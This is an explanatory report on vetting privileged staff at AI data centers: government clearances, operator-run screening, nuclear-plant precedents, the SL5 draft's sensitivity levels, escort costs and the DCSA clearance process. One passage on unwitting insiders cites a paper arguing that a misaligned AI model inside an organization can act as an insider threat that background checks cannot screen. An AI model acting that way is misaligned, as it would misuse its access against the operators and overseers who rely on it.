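# Government clearances and operator-run vetting for privileged data-center staff

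## Privileged data-center staff and the two ways to vet them

Personnel vetting is how a government or an employer decides whether to trust someone with access they could use to do serious harm. In the United States, it is routine for people who handle classified information, workers in the protected areas of nuclear power plants, and many airport staff. So far, the law does not generally require it for people who work in commercial AI data centers, where companies train and run large AI models on many thousands of specialized chips.

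A license to run such a data center could require vetting for privileged staff. The government could vet them itself through security clearances, which are findings that a person is eligible for access to classified information at a stated level. Or the operator, the company that runs the facility, could vet them under rules set by a regulator, which would also inspect the results. Nuclear plants work this second way, and airports do in part.

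Under either arrangement, the people to vet are privileged staff, meaning employees or contractors whose physical or electronic access would let them steal, alter or disable what the data center protects. Whether someone is privileged depends on their access, not their title or employer. A chip vendor's technician who swaps failed boards unaccompanied is privileged, and so is an administrator who logs in from another state. An accountant in the front office who has no access to the server halls or their systems is not.

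### What the site holds

The most valuable thing in an AI data center is the set of files holding a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper also notes that the size of the files, which run to terabytes, helps the defender. They are hard to move out unnoticed, and nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, as a researcher could with an idea for a better algorithm.

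The weights are stored in more than one place, however. During a long training run, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that allow the run to restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by another think tank, treats each checkpoint as a portable copy of the model and recommends strict access controls wherever the operator stores them. A list of people who can reach the model therefore has to include those who manage that storage.

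Encryption makes a stolen copy of the files useless unless the attacker also has the keys. Attackers usually get the keys through the systems that hold them, but IAPS also describes side-channel attacks, in which someone measures the hardware's electrical or electromagnetic emissions and works out the key from the pattern. These attacks are easier for someone who can stand next to the machine.

The specialized chips, called accelerators, are also worth stealing, since US export controls exist partly to keep the advanced ones from adversaries. Each server also has a small separate controller that lets administrators restart the server or replace its firmware (its built-in software) remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management network connecting these controllers can spread across a whole cluster, and wants operators to put that network in their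 most protected class.

The control systems for power, cooling, fire suppression and doors come last. They hold no secrets, but tampering with them can shut down the site. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on the defense of AI infrastructure, notes that a cooling failure can destroy hardware, and that someone who manipulates a facility's workloads could make its power draw jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, possibly causing further failures in the grid. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's client alert, cites an October 2026 attack on similar equipment, in which attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and warmed the stock until the shops had to throw it away.

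### What an insider can do that an outsider cannot

Unlike an outsider, an insider already has a valid badge and a working login, and knows which alarms colleagues ignore. Insiders can often do damage during ordinary duties, for example by copying a checkpoint during a planned storage migration or loading altered firmware during a repair. The size of the model weights slows theft over the network, but it is less protection against a technician who can carry drives out of the building.

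Some insiders cause harm without meaning to, and the US government definition quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) covers harm that a person does through authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly". A background check may reveal a reason to doubt someone's honesty, or a debt that a foreign service could exploit, but it can't stop an honest technician from plugging in an infected laptop. An operator has to manage that risk through controls on the work itself. Background checks also can't screen a misaligned AI model inside an organization, which the same paper argues can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from a human insider's.

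It is hard to establish how often insiders attack data centers. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches from outside, but it also says that operators have no general duty to report physical intrusions and seldom do. Without incident records to check it against, the survey ratio is weak evidence. The power grid may be a better guide, since its operators run similar control equipment. In January 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, scored the insider threat at 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact, the highest rating in its assessment. Those scores are expert judgments about another industry, though, and nobody has produced an equivalent for AI data centers.

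The cases AI companies have made public mostly concern offices. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers took the case as a sign that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

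In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that people have sought jobs at the company under false identities, and that state-backed actors or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Both warnings are useful for designing a vetting program, because a careful identity check before hiring addresses false applicants but not pressure that begins two years later.

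### The steps inside "vetting"

People use the one word for at least six pieces of work, and different bodies can do them.

The background investigation comes first and involves gathering and checking facts about the person, such as identity, past jobs, references, court records and finances. Searching records that only the government holds, especially intelligence files, is a separate step because private investigators cannot do it. Adjudication is the judgment on what the investigation found. It needs its own decision-maker because the same fact can support either approving or rejecting an applicant. For example, two applicants may owe the same amount of money, but one is paying it down under an agreed plan while the other left the debt off the form.

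Granting access is a further decision, because even a trustworthy engineer should not be able to reach encryption keys that their work doesn't involve. The program usually grants unescorted access, which is permission to enter a protected area, or act on its systems, without a vetted person watching. Someone then has to monitor the people who hold this access, since they may later fall into debt, be arrested or be approached by foreign agents. Someone also has to hear appeals, because records contain errors and a person can lose a job over a namesake's conviction.

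The table shows who does what under a clearance, operator-run vetting, and a split scheme, in which the government checks its own records and the operator does the rest. The table is simplified, and actual programs differ from it in places.

| Step | Security clearance | Operator-run vetting | Split scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Government | Operator, or a screening firm it hires | Operator |
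| Checking government-only records | Government | Government, for the few searches the rules allow (at nuclear plants, FBI criminal history) | Government |
| Adjudicating | Government | Operator's reviewing official | Government on its own records, operator on the rest |
| Granting access | Operator | Operator | Operator, which issues the badge |
| Monitoring afterwards | Government, with reports from the employer | Operator | Government and operator |
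| Hearing appeals | Government | Operator, under the regulator's rules | Whichever of the two made the adverse finding |

The reviewing official is the operator's employee who decides whether a person gets, keeps or loses unescorted access. In a clearance system, no such employee judges the person's trustworthiness. But a clearance only makes someone eligible for access, and the operator must still decide whether that person needs to enter a particular room. A license condition that required only a clearance would leave that decision unregulated.

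### What the government can see and what the operator knows

The main argument for government vetting is access to classified records. If a foreign intelligence service has been cultivating an applicant, the only trace may be in a classified file, which a company would not find however thoroughly it checked references and court records.

The government may also be unable to share what it finds without revealing how it found it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a way around this for AI labs. The government would keep the counterintelligence information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. An operator would then benefit from information it could not see itself, but it would have to act on a recommendation it cannot examine, and the person affected may find that recommendation very hard to contest.

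The operator knows what each job involves. It can tell that one "storage engineer" has a login to every checkpoint on the site while another only replaces disks that the system has already wiped. Supervisors see the person every day, and a security manager can deactivate a badge within minutes of a worrying report. A government adjudicator works from a file, without that knowledge of the job, daily contact with the person, or ability to cut off access quickly.

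But the operator also needs to fill the post. IAPS argues that private firms underinvest in security because part of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and on national security. The same argument applies to vetting. A company that rejects a scarce specialist loses out immediately, while the harm from approving the wrong person may come years later and fall largely on others. That is the reason for having a regulator inspect the operator's program and for not letting the company set its own standard of trustworthiness.

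Operators have usually vetted staff faster than the government, but the gap may be narrowing. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most candidates for clearances, says that AI is taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026). An official there said the agency is trying to have software make very small decisions and bring them to a human. Faster checks would help, but applicants also wait for adjudication, so the claim is not yet a reason to plan on clearances within hours.

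### The rules as of December 2026

No federal law requires clearances or regulated vetting for the staff of commercial AI data centers as a class. The American Security Project stated this in June 2026, and the federal measures of the following months, described below, did not change it. The group attributes the gap to data centers not being one of the 16 sectors that the government designates as critical infrastructure. That explanation seems too simple, because designation brings a lead agency and federal coordination but does not by itself require anyone to run a background check. The vetting rules for nuclear plants and airports come from statutes specific to those industries.

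Some government requirements apply to commercial data centers because of the work they take on. Staff who handle classified information need clearances wherever they work. Cloud services sold to federal agencies fall under FedRAMP, the government's security authorization program, which includes physical security requirements meant to deter insiders. Those requirements apply only to a company's federal service, not to the rest of its business.

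Other federal rules affect staffing indirectly. WilmerHale advises data-center developers to account for government review of foreign investment, export controls and the Justice Department's Data Security Program. That program requires companies to consider whether an employment arrangement could give certain foreign-linked people access to protected data. It restricts who may access some kinds of data but does not set up a procedure for deciding whether an employee is trustworthy.

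The closest thing to an upcoming requirement is in defense contracting. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the yearly defense policy law, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI the department buys. The framework is to cover workforce risks, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that once the framework exists, the department must write it into its contracting rules, and the framework will then bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. It would not apply to an operator with no defense work.

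Two 2026 proposals in Congress would not require AI companies to screen staff. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Secretary of Defense issue voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would make large AI developers publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it. The framework would have to cover nine matters, including cybersecurity for unreleased weights but not staff screening. These duties would fall on the model's developer, which may not be the company that runs the data center.

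The executive branch has relied on voluntary agreements. Six AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord covers how models behave and who checks the controls on them, and it creates no regulatory requirements. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a separate voluntary framework for government review of models before release has companies hold the models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit which employees can use them. Limiting access reduces the number of employees who must be trusted, but it does not test whether they are trustworthy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 only offers help with vetting to companies that want it.

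Security standards only partly fill the gap. IAPS found no standard written specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation compared general-purpose standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models and concluded that they were not designed for that setting. Its summary lists key gaps in areas such as network traffic, firmware, checkpoints and monitoring, but does not list personnel screening. It recommends starting from the high-impact controls in Special Publication 800-53, the catalog of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and adding what AI requires.

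Control PS-3 in that catalog requires an organization to screen people before authorizing their access to a system, and to rescreen them under conditions it defines. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard that many data centers certify against, similarly calls for background checks in proportion to the risk. Neither specifies which records to search when vetting someone who can copy model weights, or which findings should disqualify them. An operator that followed its own policy could pass an audit with either a thorough investigation or a fairly thin commercial one. The SL5 standard, a proposal for very high AI security, does call for levels of vetting based on each person's level of access.

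Any other vetting is voluntary. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), leading AI developers promised to invest in insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. Anthropic says it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring, and Constantin reports that it has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. Headcounts show that a company is spending money on the problem, but not whom it screens, what it searches or how often it turns someone down. A regulator would need all of that information before accepting a company's existing program as a condition of a license.

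## Deciding who must be vetted and who can be escorted

Before an operator investigates anyone, it has to sort jobs by the harm their holders could do, then decide which jobs need an investigation and how thorough each one should be. If it overlooks a job that lets someone copy the weights, nothing later in the program will correct the mistake. Investigating everyone, however, takes up investigators' time on people who could do little damage and leaves posts empty while applicants wait.

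Some people can enter a protected area without vetting if a vetted person stays with them while they work. Escorting suits a specialist who comes once a year. It is much less practical for contractors who come every day, and a site that depends on it may need more escorts than guards.

### Rating the job before the person

US federal agencies rate each position before they investigate the person who will fill it. They use the Position Designation System of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to assess two kinds of harm. One is the damage that misconduct in the job could do to the efficiency or integrity of government service. This damage determines the position's risk level, which is low, moderate or high under Part 731 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

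The other is harm to national security. Part 1400 of the same title grades sensitive positions by the damage their holders could cause: noncritical-sensitive (significant or serious damage), critical-sensitive (exceptionally grave damage) and special-sensitive (inestimable damage). The two ratings together determine the level of investigation. Under a Defense Department checklist in STIG Viewer's *Validation Procedures for Security Clearance Issuance (Classified Systems and/or Physical Access Granted)* (2025), staffing documents list the clearance each position needs, and the organization confirms each person's clearance in official databases.

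A data center could use the same method but would need different wording, because a security manager would find it hard to classify a storage engineer by "exceptionally grave damage". A regulator would need a scale based on what the site protects. The top grade might cover anyone who could copy the model weights in usable form without help. The next might cover people who could alter firmware, disable the alarms or shut down the cooling.

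The operator can change who the words "acting alone" apply to. If releasing an encryption key takes two people's approval, neither can steal the model without the other, and the operator may be able to place both jobs a grade lower. It should do so only if the system enforces the approval requirement, because a written policy that one administrator can bypass does not reduce what that administrator could do.

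NIST has not yet produced such a scale for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, leaves personnel to a related initiative. Its map of the computing environment still helps with sorting technical jobs. It adapts a map for scientific supercomputers that has separate zones for computing, storage, access and management. In the supercomputer version, administrators use the management zone to configure storage, user identities, auditing and monitoring. Someone who controls both identities and audit logs could give themselves access to the weights and then erase the record, so that job belongs in the top grade even if its holder doesn't normally work with models.

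Ratings also need an outside check, since an operator in a hurry to fill a post may rate the job too low. A regulator that inspected only the investigations would miss this, because every file could be complete for the rating the operator had chosen. Inspectors would need to compare a sample of ratings with the permissions on people's badges and accounts.

### Where the nuclear rule draws its line

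The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, lists the people a plant must vet. The list is in *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It begins with anyone who will have unescorted access to the protected area (the part of the plant inside the security barrier) or to the vital areas within it, which contain the equipment most important to safety.

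The list covers anyone whose duties let them act "by electronic means, either on site or remotely" in ways that could harm the plant's operational safety, security or emergency preparedness. It also includes the reviewing officials and the people who defend the plant, such as armed officers and alarm station operators. A plant can choose to add other people.

The electronic clause is the part most worth copying, because a rule that covered only physical access would miss administrators who work remotely. But the clause sets no minimum level of harm, and almost anyone with a login at a data center could harm its security a little, so a broad reading would cover every researcher who submits a training job.

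A license condition could avoid this by naming the abilities that require vetting. It might cover anyone who can, on site or remotely, copy or decrypt weights, change firmware or security settings, give other people access, or interrupt power or cooling. The operator could then identify most of these people from its own records of badge and account permissions, and an inspector could do the same to check the result.

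Among vetted people, the nuclear rule sets stricter requirements for those whose jobs are critical to the plant. Their first psychological assessment includes a clinical interview, and the plant rechecks their criminal and credit histories at least every three years instead of every five. This group includes reactor operators, network administrators, the IT staff who secure plant networks, people who can grant access, and people who search for contraband. A data center could easily overlook the last two jobs because neither requires a login to the computing systems.

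Vetting alone does not give nuclear plant staff access to every area. For each vital area, the plant keeps a list of people who have a continuing need to enter it, and the manager who directs their work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. A data center could do the same for its key-storage room and for accounts that can read checkpoints, because people otherwise tend to keep old permissions when they change teams.

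The NRC has also begun to vary the requirement by plant. It says some reactors licensed under its newer Part 53 rules may follow graded performance objectives instead of the standard program. A similar argument supports treating a site that trains frontier models differently from one that only runs older models whose weights anyone can download.

### An illustrative site of 400 people

An imaginary data center has 400 staff. Its 20 administrators can reach the weights or the keys. Another 80 are hands-on hardware technicians, including those who maintain the power and cooling equipment, and 60 are security officers, including those who watch the alarms and issue badges. The other 240 work in areas such as planning, deliveries and the front office.

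| Group | People | What one person could do alone | Vetting needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 20 | Copy a usable model, possibly from off site | Deepest |
| Hardware technicians | 80 | Remove drives, alter firmware, damage servers or cooling | Full |
| Security officers | 60 | Let an intruder in, ignore an alarm, issue a false badge | Full |
| Others | 240 | Little, if they have no access to the halls or control systems | Ordinary hiring checks |

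By this count, 160 of the 400 are privileged staff. The number depends on the condition in the last row. Planners are also privileged if they can walk through the server halls to reach the canteen, and so is a delivery clerk if an old account lets them log in to the building controls. Moving a door or deleting an account is cheaper than vetting another person and doesn't intrude on anyone's private life, so an operator should look for such changes before it finalizes the list.

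The site also has 100 four-hour contractor visits a day. The contractors may need to enter the same halls as the privileged staff, and the operator has to decide whether to vet or escort each one.

### The five levels of the SL5 draft

The most detailed scheme written for AI companies comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI lab decision-makers, data center operators, chip providers and government representatives among the project's participants. A 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, defined "Security Level 5" as security that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

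*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) with no legal force. Few commercial sites are built to resist such an attacker, so a regulator should treat the draft as the strict end of the range.

The draft standard assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is baseline corporate access, and SenL-5 is for "custodians" of the weights. A separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the task force dates to November 2025, defines the levels in between, so an operator cannot classify its positions from the standard alone. The organization reviews the ratings every year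 and whenever a position changes significantly.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and references | Also two-person approval of certain actions, notice of travel |
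| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and references | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The draft calls the disclosure form a "Private SF-86". It is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire that people complete for a government clearance, but the company checks the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The private form is also a weaker deterrent to lying, because a deliberate lie on the government's form is a federal crime, while a lie to an employer normally leads only to the loss of the job.

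Requiring the form at every level seems excessive. An office worker at SenL-1 would hand over much the same personal history as a custodian of the weights, and the company would have to protect files that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. A short form for the lower levels would reduce that risk without weakening the vetting much.

Monitoring varies more between levels than the frequency of repeat screening, which ranges from every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5. At the lowest two levels, monitoring consists of periodic criminal checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the company intensively monitors what the person does on the most restricted systems.

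#### Who may enter, and in what company

The draft's strictest personnel rule concerns its "Red Zones", the physically hardened areas that must contain any system with a network path to protected information. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must accompany everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, for as long as they are inside, and the organization logs everything they do there.

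At the illustrative site, this rule would change who needs the deepest vetting. Only the 20 administrators seem to need SenL-5 based on their access to weights, but the 80 technicians work all day in the server halls, which are Red Zones. The administrators cannot escort that many technicians and also do their own jobs, so the technicians would need SenL-5 as well. That makes 100 people at the top level, plus any security officers who patrol inside. Offices may be affected too, because the draft places every location where people use the protected network inside a Red Zone.

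Working in pairs also limits how many jobs the technicians can do at once. If the 80 technicians each work 40 hours a week and the site runs around the clock, an average of 19 are on duty at any time, enough for nine pairs. Holidays, sickness and training would reduce that number. Repairs would be slower if an operator adopted the rule without hiring more technicians.

The rule must also define "present", because two technicians at opposite ends of a large hall are both present but can't see what the other is doing. To prevent theft or tampering, each must be able to see the other's hands and screen, and know enough about the task to recognize a wrong step.

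The draft separately requires dual authorization for commands. Two people must approve a sensitive operation before the system will carry it out, and for operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The organization can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person's part works alone. Thiergart and colleagues call dual authorization especially important because private vetting offers limited protection against sophisticated adversaries.

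Two people can still conspire, so NIST's guidance on the control suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also warns about situations where safety requires an immediate response. If cooling fails overnight, the technician on duty should be able to open a valve without waiting for a colleague. An operator could let one person take any of a short list of emergency actions alone, with an automatic alert to the security desk and a review the next day.

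#### The later text

The SL5 Task Force has since revised the screening requirement. In a preview copy of its web edition, *Personnel Screening* no longer mentions the Private SF-86 and instead offers two paths. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates. The task force considers this the strongest assurance, but it may need new legal authority. The second is the five-level framework, which AI companies could adopt without the government, although the task force thinks government information would improve it greatly.

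*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard as still at version 0.1, updated on June 4, 2026. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the same preview, still requires SenL-5 and two people in Red Zones.

The revision presents the choice more clearly, but the March draft already listed the central doubt, whether private vetting can ever be sufficient at this level, as an open question. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on the RAND report that defined the level, argues for government help. The paper proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work with the agency that investigates clearance candidates to develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. It cites the NRC as a precedent for any changes to employment law this might require.

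The levels also have no record of use. The team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with AI companies, according to *Guy*, a profile by the research program MATS of someone who co-wrote the draft. Until someone tries the vetting scheme on real staff, nobody will know how many applicants it would reject or how many specialists would refuse to apply.

### What escorting costs and how it fails

An escort has to keep the visitor in sight, understand what the visitor is doing, and be willing to stop it. This is hard to provide on a large scale. At the illustrative site, a hundred four-hour visits a day add up to 400 visitor-hours. The last column below assumes visits seven days a week and escorts who work five.

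| Arrangement | Escort-hours a day | Eight-hour shifts a day | Full-time escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One escort for four visitors | 100 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| One escort for each visitor | 400 | 50 | 70 |
| Two escorts for each visitor | 800 | 100 | 140 |

One-to-one escorting would take 70 full-time people, more than the site's 60 security officers. The last row follows a literal reading of the SL5 draft, which requires two authorized people in a Red Zone. An unvetted visitor does not count as one of them, so each visitor working alone there would need two escorts. The total would be lower where several visitors in the same hall shared a second escort.

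These figures are also averages. If all 100 visitors arrive at 8 a.m., the site needs 25 escorts at the four-to-one ratio and 100 at one-to-one. Without them, visitors wait in the lobby or go in with too few escorts. A site that relies on escorting therefore has to schedule its contractors, and urgent repairs will disrupt the schedule.

The four-to-one ratio is cheaper, but it works only if the four visitors stay together. One escort can watch four people painting a corridor, but can see at most one of them if they are replacing parts in four different rows of racks. A fixed ratio for the whole site will provide more escorts than needed in some rooms and too few in others, so the operator should set the ratio by task and line of sight.

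Escorts who don't understand the work are a harder problem. A guard can see a vendor's engineer plug a laptop into a server but cannot tell whether the firmware it loads is the approved version. When maintenance workers lack the necessary clearance or authorization, NIST's catalog requires their escorts to be fully cleared and "technically qualified", according to the text in Cloudaware's *MA-5(1) Maintenance Personnel*.

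People with those qualifications are scarce. If the illustrative site used its own hardware technicians as escorts, one-to-one escorting would take 50 of the roughly 57 technician shifts available on an average day, leaving about seven for maintenance. Technicians are needed only for visits where the work itself is the danger, because guards can handle those where the danger is that someone will wander off or carry something out.

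An escort who understands the work may still fail to stop it. A junior technician may hesitate to interrupt a vendor's senior engineer while a large training run stands idle, especially if the technician's manager is asking when it will restart. The operator can help by giving escorts written authority to halt any job and by not assigning them other tasks during the visit.

Escorting can also let someone who fails vetting return as a visitor and do the same work while a guard watches. The nuclear rule prevents this. If one plant has denied a person access, no plant may let them into a protected area, even under escort, or let them take sensitive actions electronically under supervision, until they have completed the full initial vetting process. The ban depends on plants sharing their access decisions. AI data centers have no system for sharing such decisions, so a license condition that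 copied the ban would also have to create one.

Staff need a quick way to tell who should have an escort. GCSB's *Escorting Uncleared Personnel* (2025), a New Zealand government security manual, recommends displaying an up-to-date list of the people who may enter alone inside each Top Secret area, so that nobody has to look up each person's status every time. GCSB also advises keeping the list out of view from outside, because an outsider could use it to choose whom to approach. The manual treats recording escorted visits for later audit as standard practice.

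### Which contractors to vet

Vetting costs depend on the number of people, while escorting costs depend on the number of visits. Suppose that vetting one contractor costs as much as 40 hours of an escort's time. With one-to-one escorting, vetting becomes cheaper after ten four-hour visits. If one escort can watch four people at once, vetting becomes cheaper only after 40 visits per contractor. An operator can make this calculation from its own costs and gate records but should not decide on cost alone, because some work is too sensitive for an unvetted person, however rarely they visit.

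If regular contractors made 60 of the illustrative site's 100 daily visits, vetting them would leave 40 visits to escort. One-to-one escorting would then take 20 shifts a day instead of 50. Contracting companies could do some of this vetting for the operator. The nuclear rule lets a plant accept a contractor's own vetting program, although only the plant can grant access.

Construction crews are the hardest group to vet, because they are large and change from week to week. The nuclear rule requires a new plant to have its vetting program running before fuel enters the protected area. A data center could likewise start its program before the first accelerators arrive, because someone could tamper with them from then on. Earlier work still matters, because cables, door controllers and cameras stay after the crew leaves. The operator can vet the few people who install those systems and have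 someone else inspect the work before the walls are closed.

Construction continues at many AI sites after the first halls start running. If a solid barrier separates the construction area from the live halls, and each side has its own gates and power, most of the crew can work without vetting or escorts. A small vetted team can then connect the new hall to the old one as a separate job.

Few engineers from the companies that make the chips, servers and network equipment need access, but they can do great harm, and they often understand the equipment better than anyone at the site. An escort is a weak safeguard against someone who knows the equipment better than the escort does. Engineers who are based at the site or come every week should go through the same vetting as the operator's own technicians. The SL5 draft similarly assigns outside developers their own sensitivity levels.

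NIST's catalog is stricter for classified systems, where maintenance workers must hold clearances for at least the highest level of information on the system, according to Cloudaware's *MA-5(2) Maintenance Personnel*. The Defense Department checklist requires a Secret clearance even for unescorted access near equipment for SIPRNet, the department's network for secret information.

A commercial site can escort an engineer who comes for a single unusual fault if it limits what the escort has to notice. Before the visit, the site's staff can remove the storage drives and erase the machine's memory. They can also supply the laptop, check the firmware's digital signature themselves, and keep any part the engineer removes. With these precautions, the escort mainly has to make sure the engineer works on the right machine.

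Electricians and cooling mechanics don't need to see data, but they can stop the site or damage its hardware. Those on a standing maintenance contract will learn which switch controls which hall, so the operator should vet them. For one-off jobs, a facilities technician makes a better escort than a guard, because the technician knows which breakers the visitor has no reason to touch. A mistake or an attack does less damage if staff isolate the equipment from the live system before the work starts.

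Cleaners are easier to watch, since anyone can see that a cleaner has no reason to open a rack. But they come daily, often at night when few others are around, and the contractor may replace them often, so vetting each new cleaner for the server halls could become a constant expense. Instead, the operator can lock the racks and bring cleaners into the halls as a group with one escort, or have technicians clean the halls. Cleaners who work only in the offices need neither vetting nor an escort if their badges open only the offices.

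Contract guards need vetting from the start. They respond alone to alarms and escort other people, so they can't do their job if they need escorts themselves. The nuclear rule covers security officers based on their duties, regardless of who employs them. A data center should also vet guards at an off-site monitoring center, who may be able to unlock doors or silence alarms without visiting the site.

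A site can overlook remote support staff because they never come through the gate. A cooling company's technician with a permanent login to the controls is as privileged as a mechanic standing beside the pumps, and needs the same vetting. For occasional support, an administrator can open a session for one task, watch the screen and close the session afterwards. This is a form of escorting, and like escorting in person, it fails when the escort cannot follow the work. The "digital escorts" who have supervised foreign engineers on government systems have had this problem with the commands they were watching.

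The SL5 draft rules out remote support on its protected network, which has no connection to the outside. Other sites can avoid much of the risk without going that far. For many faults, the operator can send redacted logs to the vendor, then have one of its own vetted administrators review the suggested fix and type it in.

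## Putting staff through a government security clearance

The obvious way for the government to vet an operator's privileged staff would be the procedure it already uses for defense contractors. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Defense Department and many civilian agencies. But the procedure is slow, and most data-center staff could not enter it under current rules.

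### From sponsorship to a decision

A company can apply for clearances only if a federal agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, sponsors it. The sponsor must state that the company needs access to classified information for a contract or another government purpose.

DCSA then decides whether the company is eligible, a finding called a facility clearance even though it concerns the company more than the building. The company signs a security agreement with the government, and a few of its managers must get personal clearances. These include the senior manager responsible for the business, the facility security officer who runs the security program, and the official in charge of guarding against insider threats.

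Many data centers would have to repeat this step several times. If one company owns the building, another runs the servers and a third maintains the cooling, each needs its own facility clearance before it can put its employees forward for clearance. A small cooling contractor might decide the contract isn't worth the effort of getting one.

DCSA also checks whether foreign owners, lenders or customers could influence the company. The company must disclose, for example, any foreign person who holds 5 percent or more of its shares. If DCSA finds a risk, it can still grant the clearance once the company limits the foreign party's power. A board resolution may be enough if the foreign party is a minority investor with no right to a board seat. If a foreign parent controls the company, DCSA may require a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the parent's shares.

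DCSA aims to finish its review of the company and its foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90 percent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It also aims to have any required limits on foreign influence in place within 45 days on average. An operator with a complicated group of investors will probably be among the slower cases.

Staff can then begin their own applications. The facility security officer confirms that a person needs classified access, and the person fills in the SF-86, which covers about ten years of homes and jobs, along with foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The company can start this process before the person's first day if they have accepted a written offer. Agency officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that people usually take three to ten days to complete the form (*Personnel Security Clearances*,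 2025).

The applicant also gives fingerprints, which go to the FBI for a criminal-history search. In the spring of 2026, investigators sent back 2.9 percent of cases for faults such as missing fingerprints or a request for the wrong level of investigation, and each returned case took an average of 12.5 days to fix. These figures come from the third-quarter *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. An operator can avoid most of this delay by checking each application before submitting it.

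While the investigation runs, DCSA may grant an interim determination, now officially called temporary eligibility, based on the form and some early record checks. Temporary eligibility lets the person start cleared work before the final decision.

The investigation for a Secret clearance relies mainly on records, such as police, court, credit and federal agency files. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them, including employers, references and neighbors. They follow up on discrepancies, such as a job the applicant left off the form.

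An adjudicator then judges the results under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued and which took effect in 2017. It has 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
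- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline describes a concern, the facts that would raise it and the facts that would reduce it. Under the foreign influence guideline, for instance, a storage engineer whose brother works for a foreign defense ministry would raise a concern. The adjudicator would consider how close the two are, what the brother does, and how strong the engineer's ties to the United States are. Few facts disqualify anyone automatically, although federal law bars agencies from clearing a current unlawful user of a controlled substance. The adjudicator must weigh the whole person and resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

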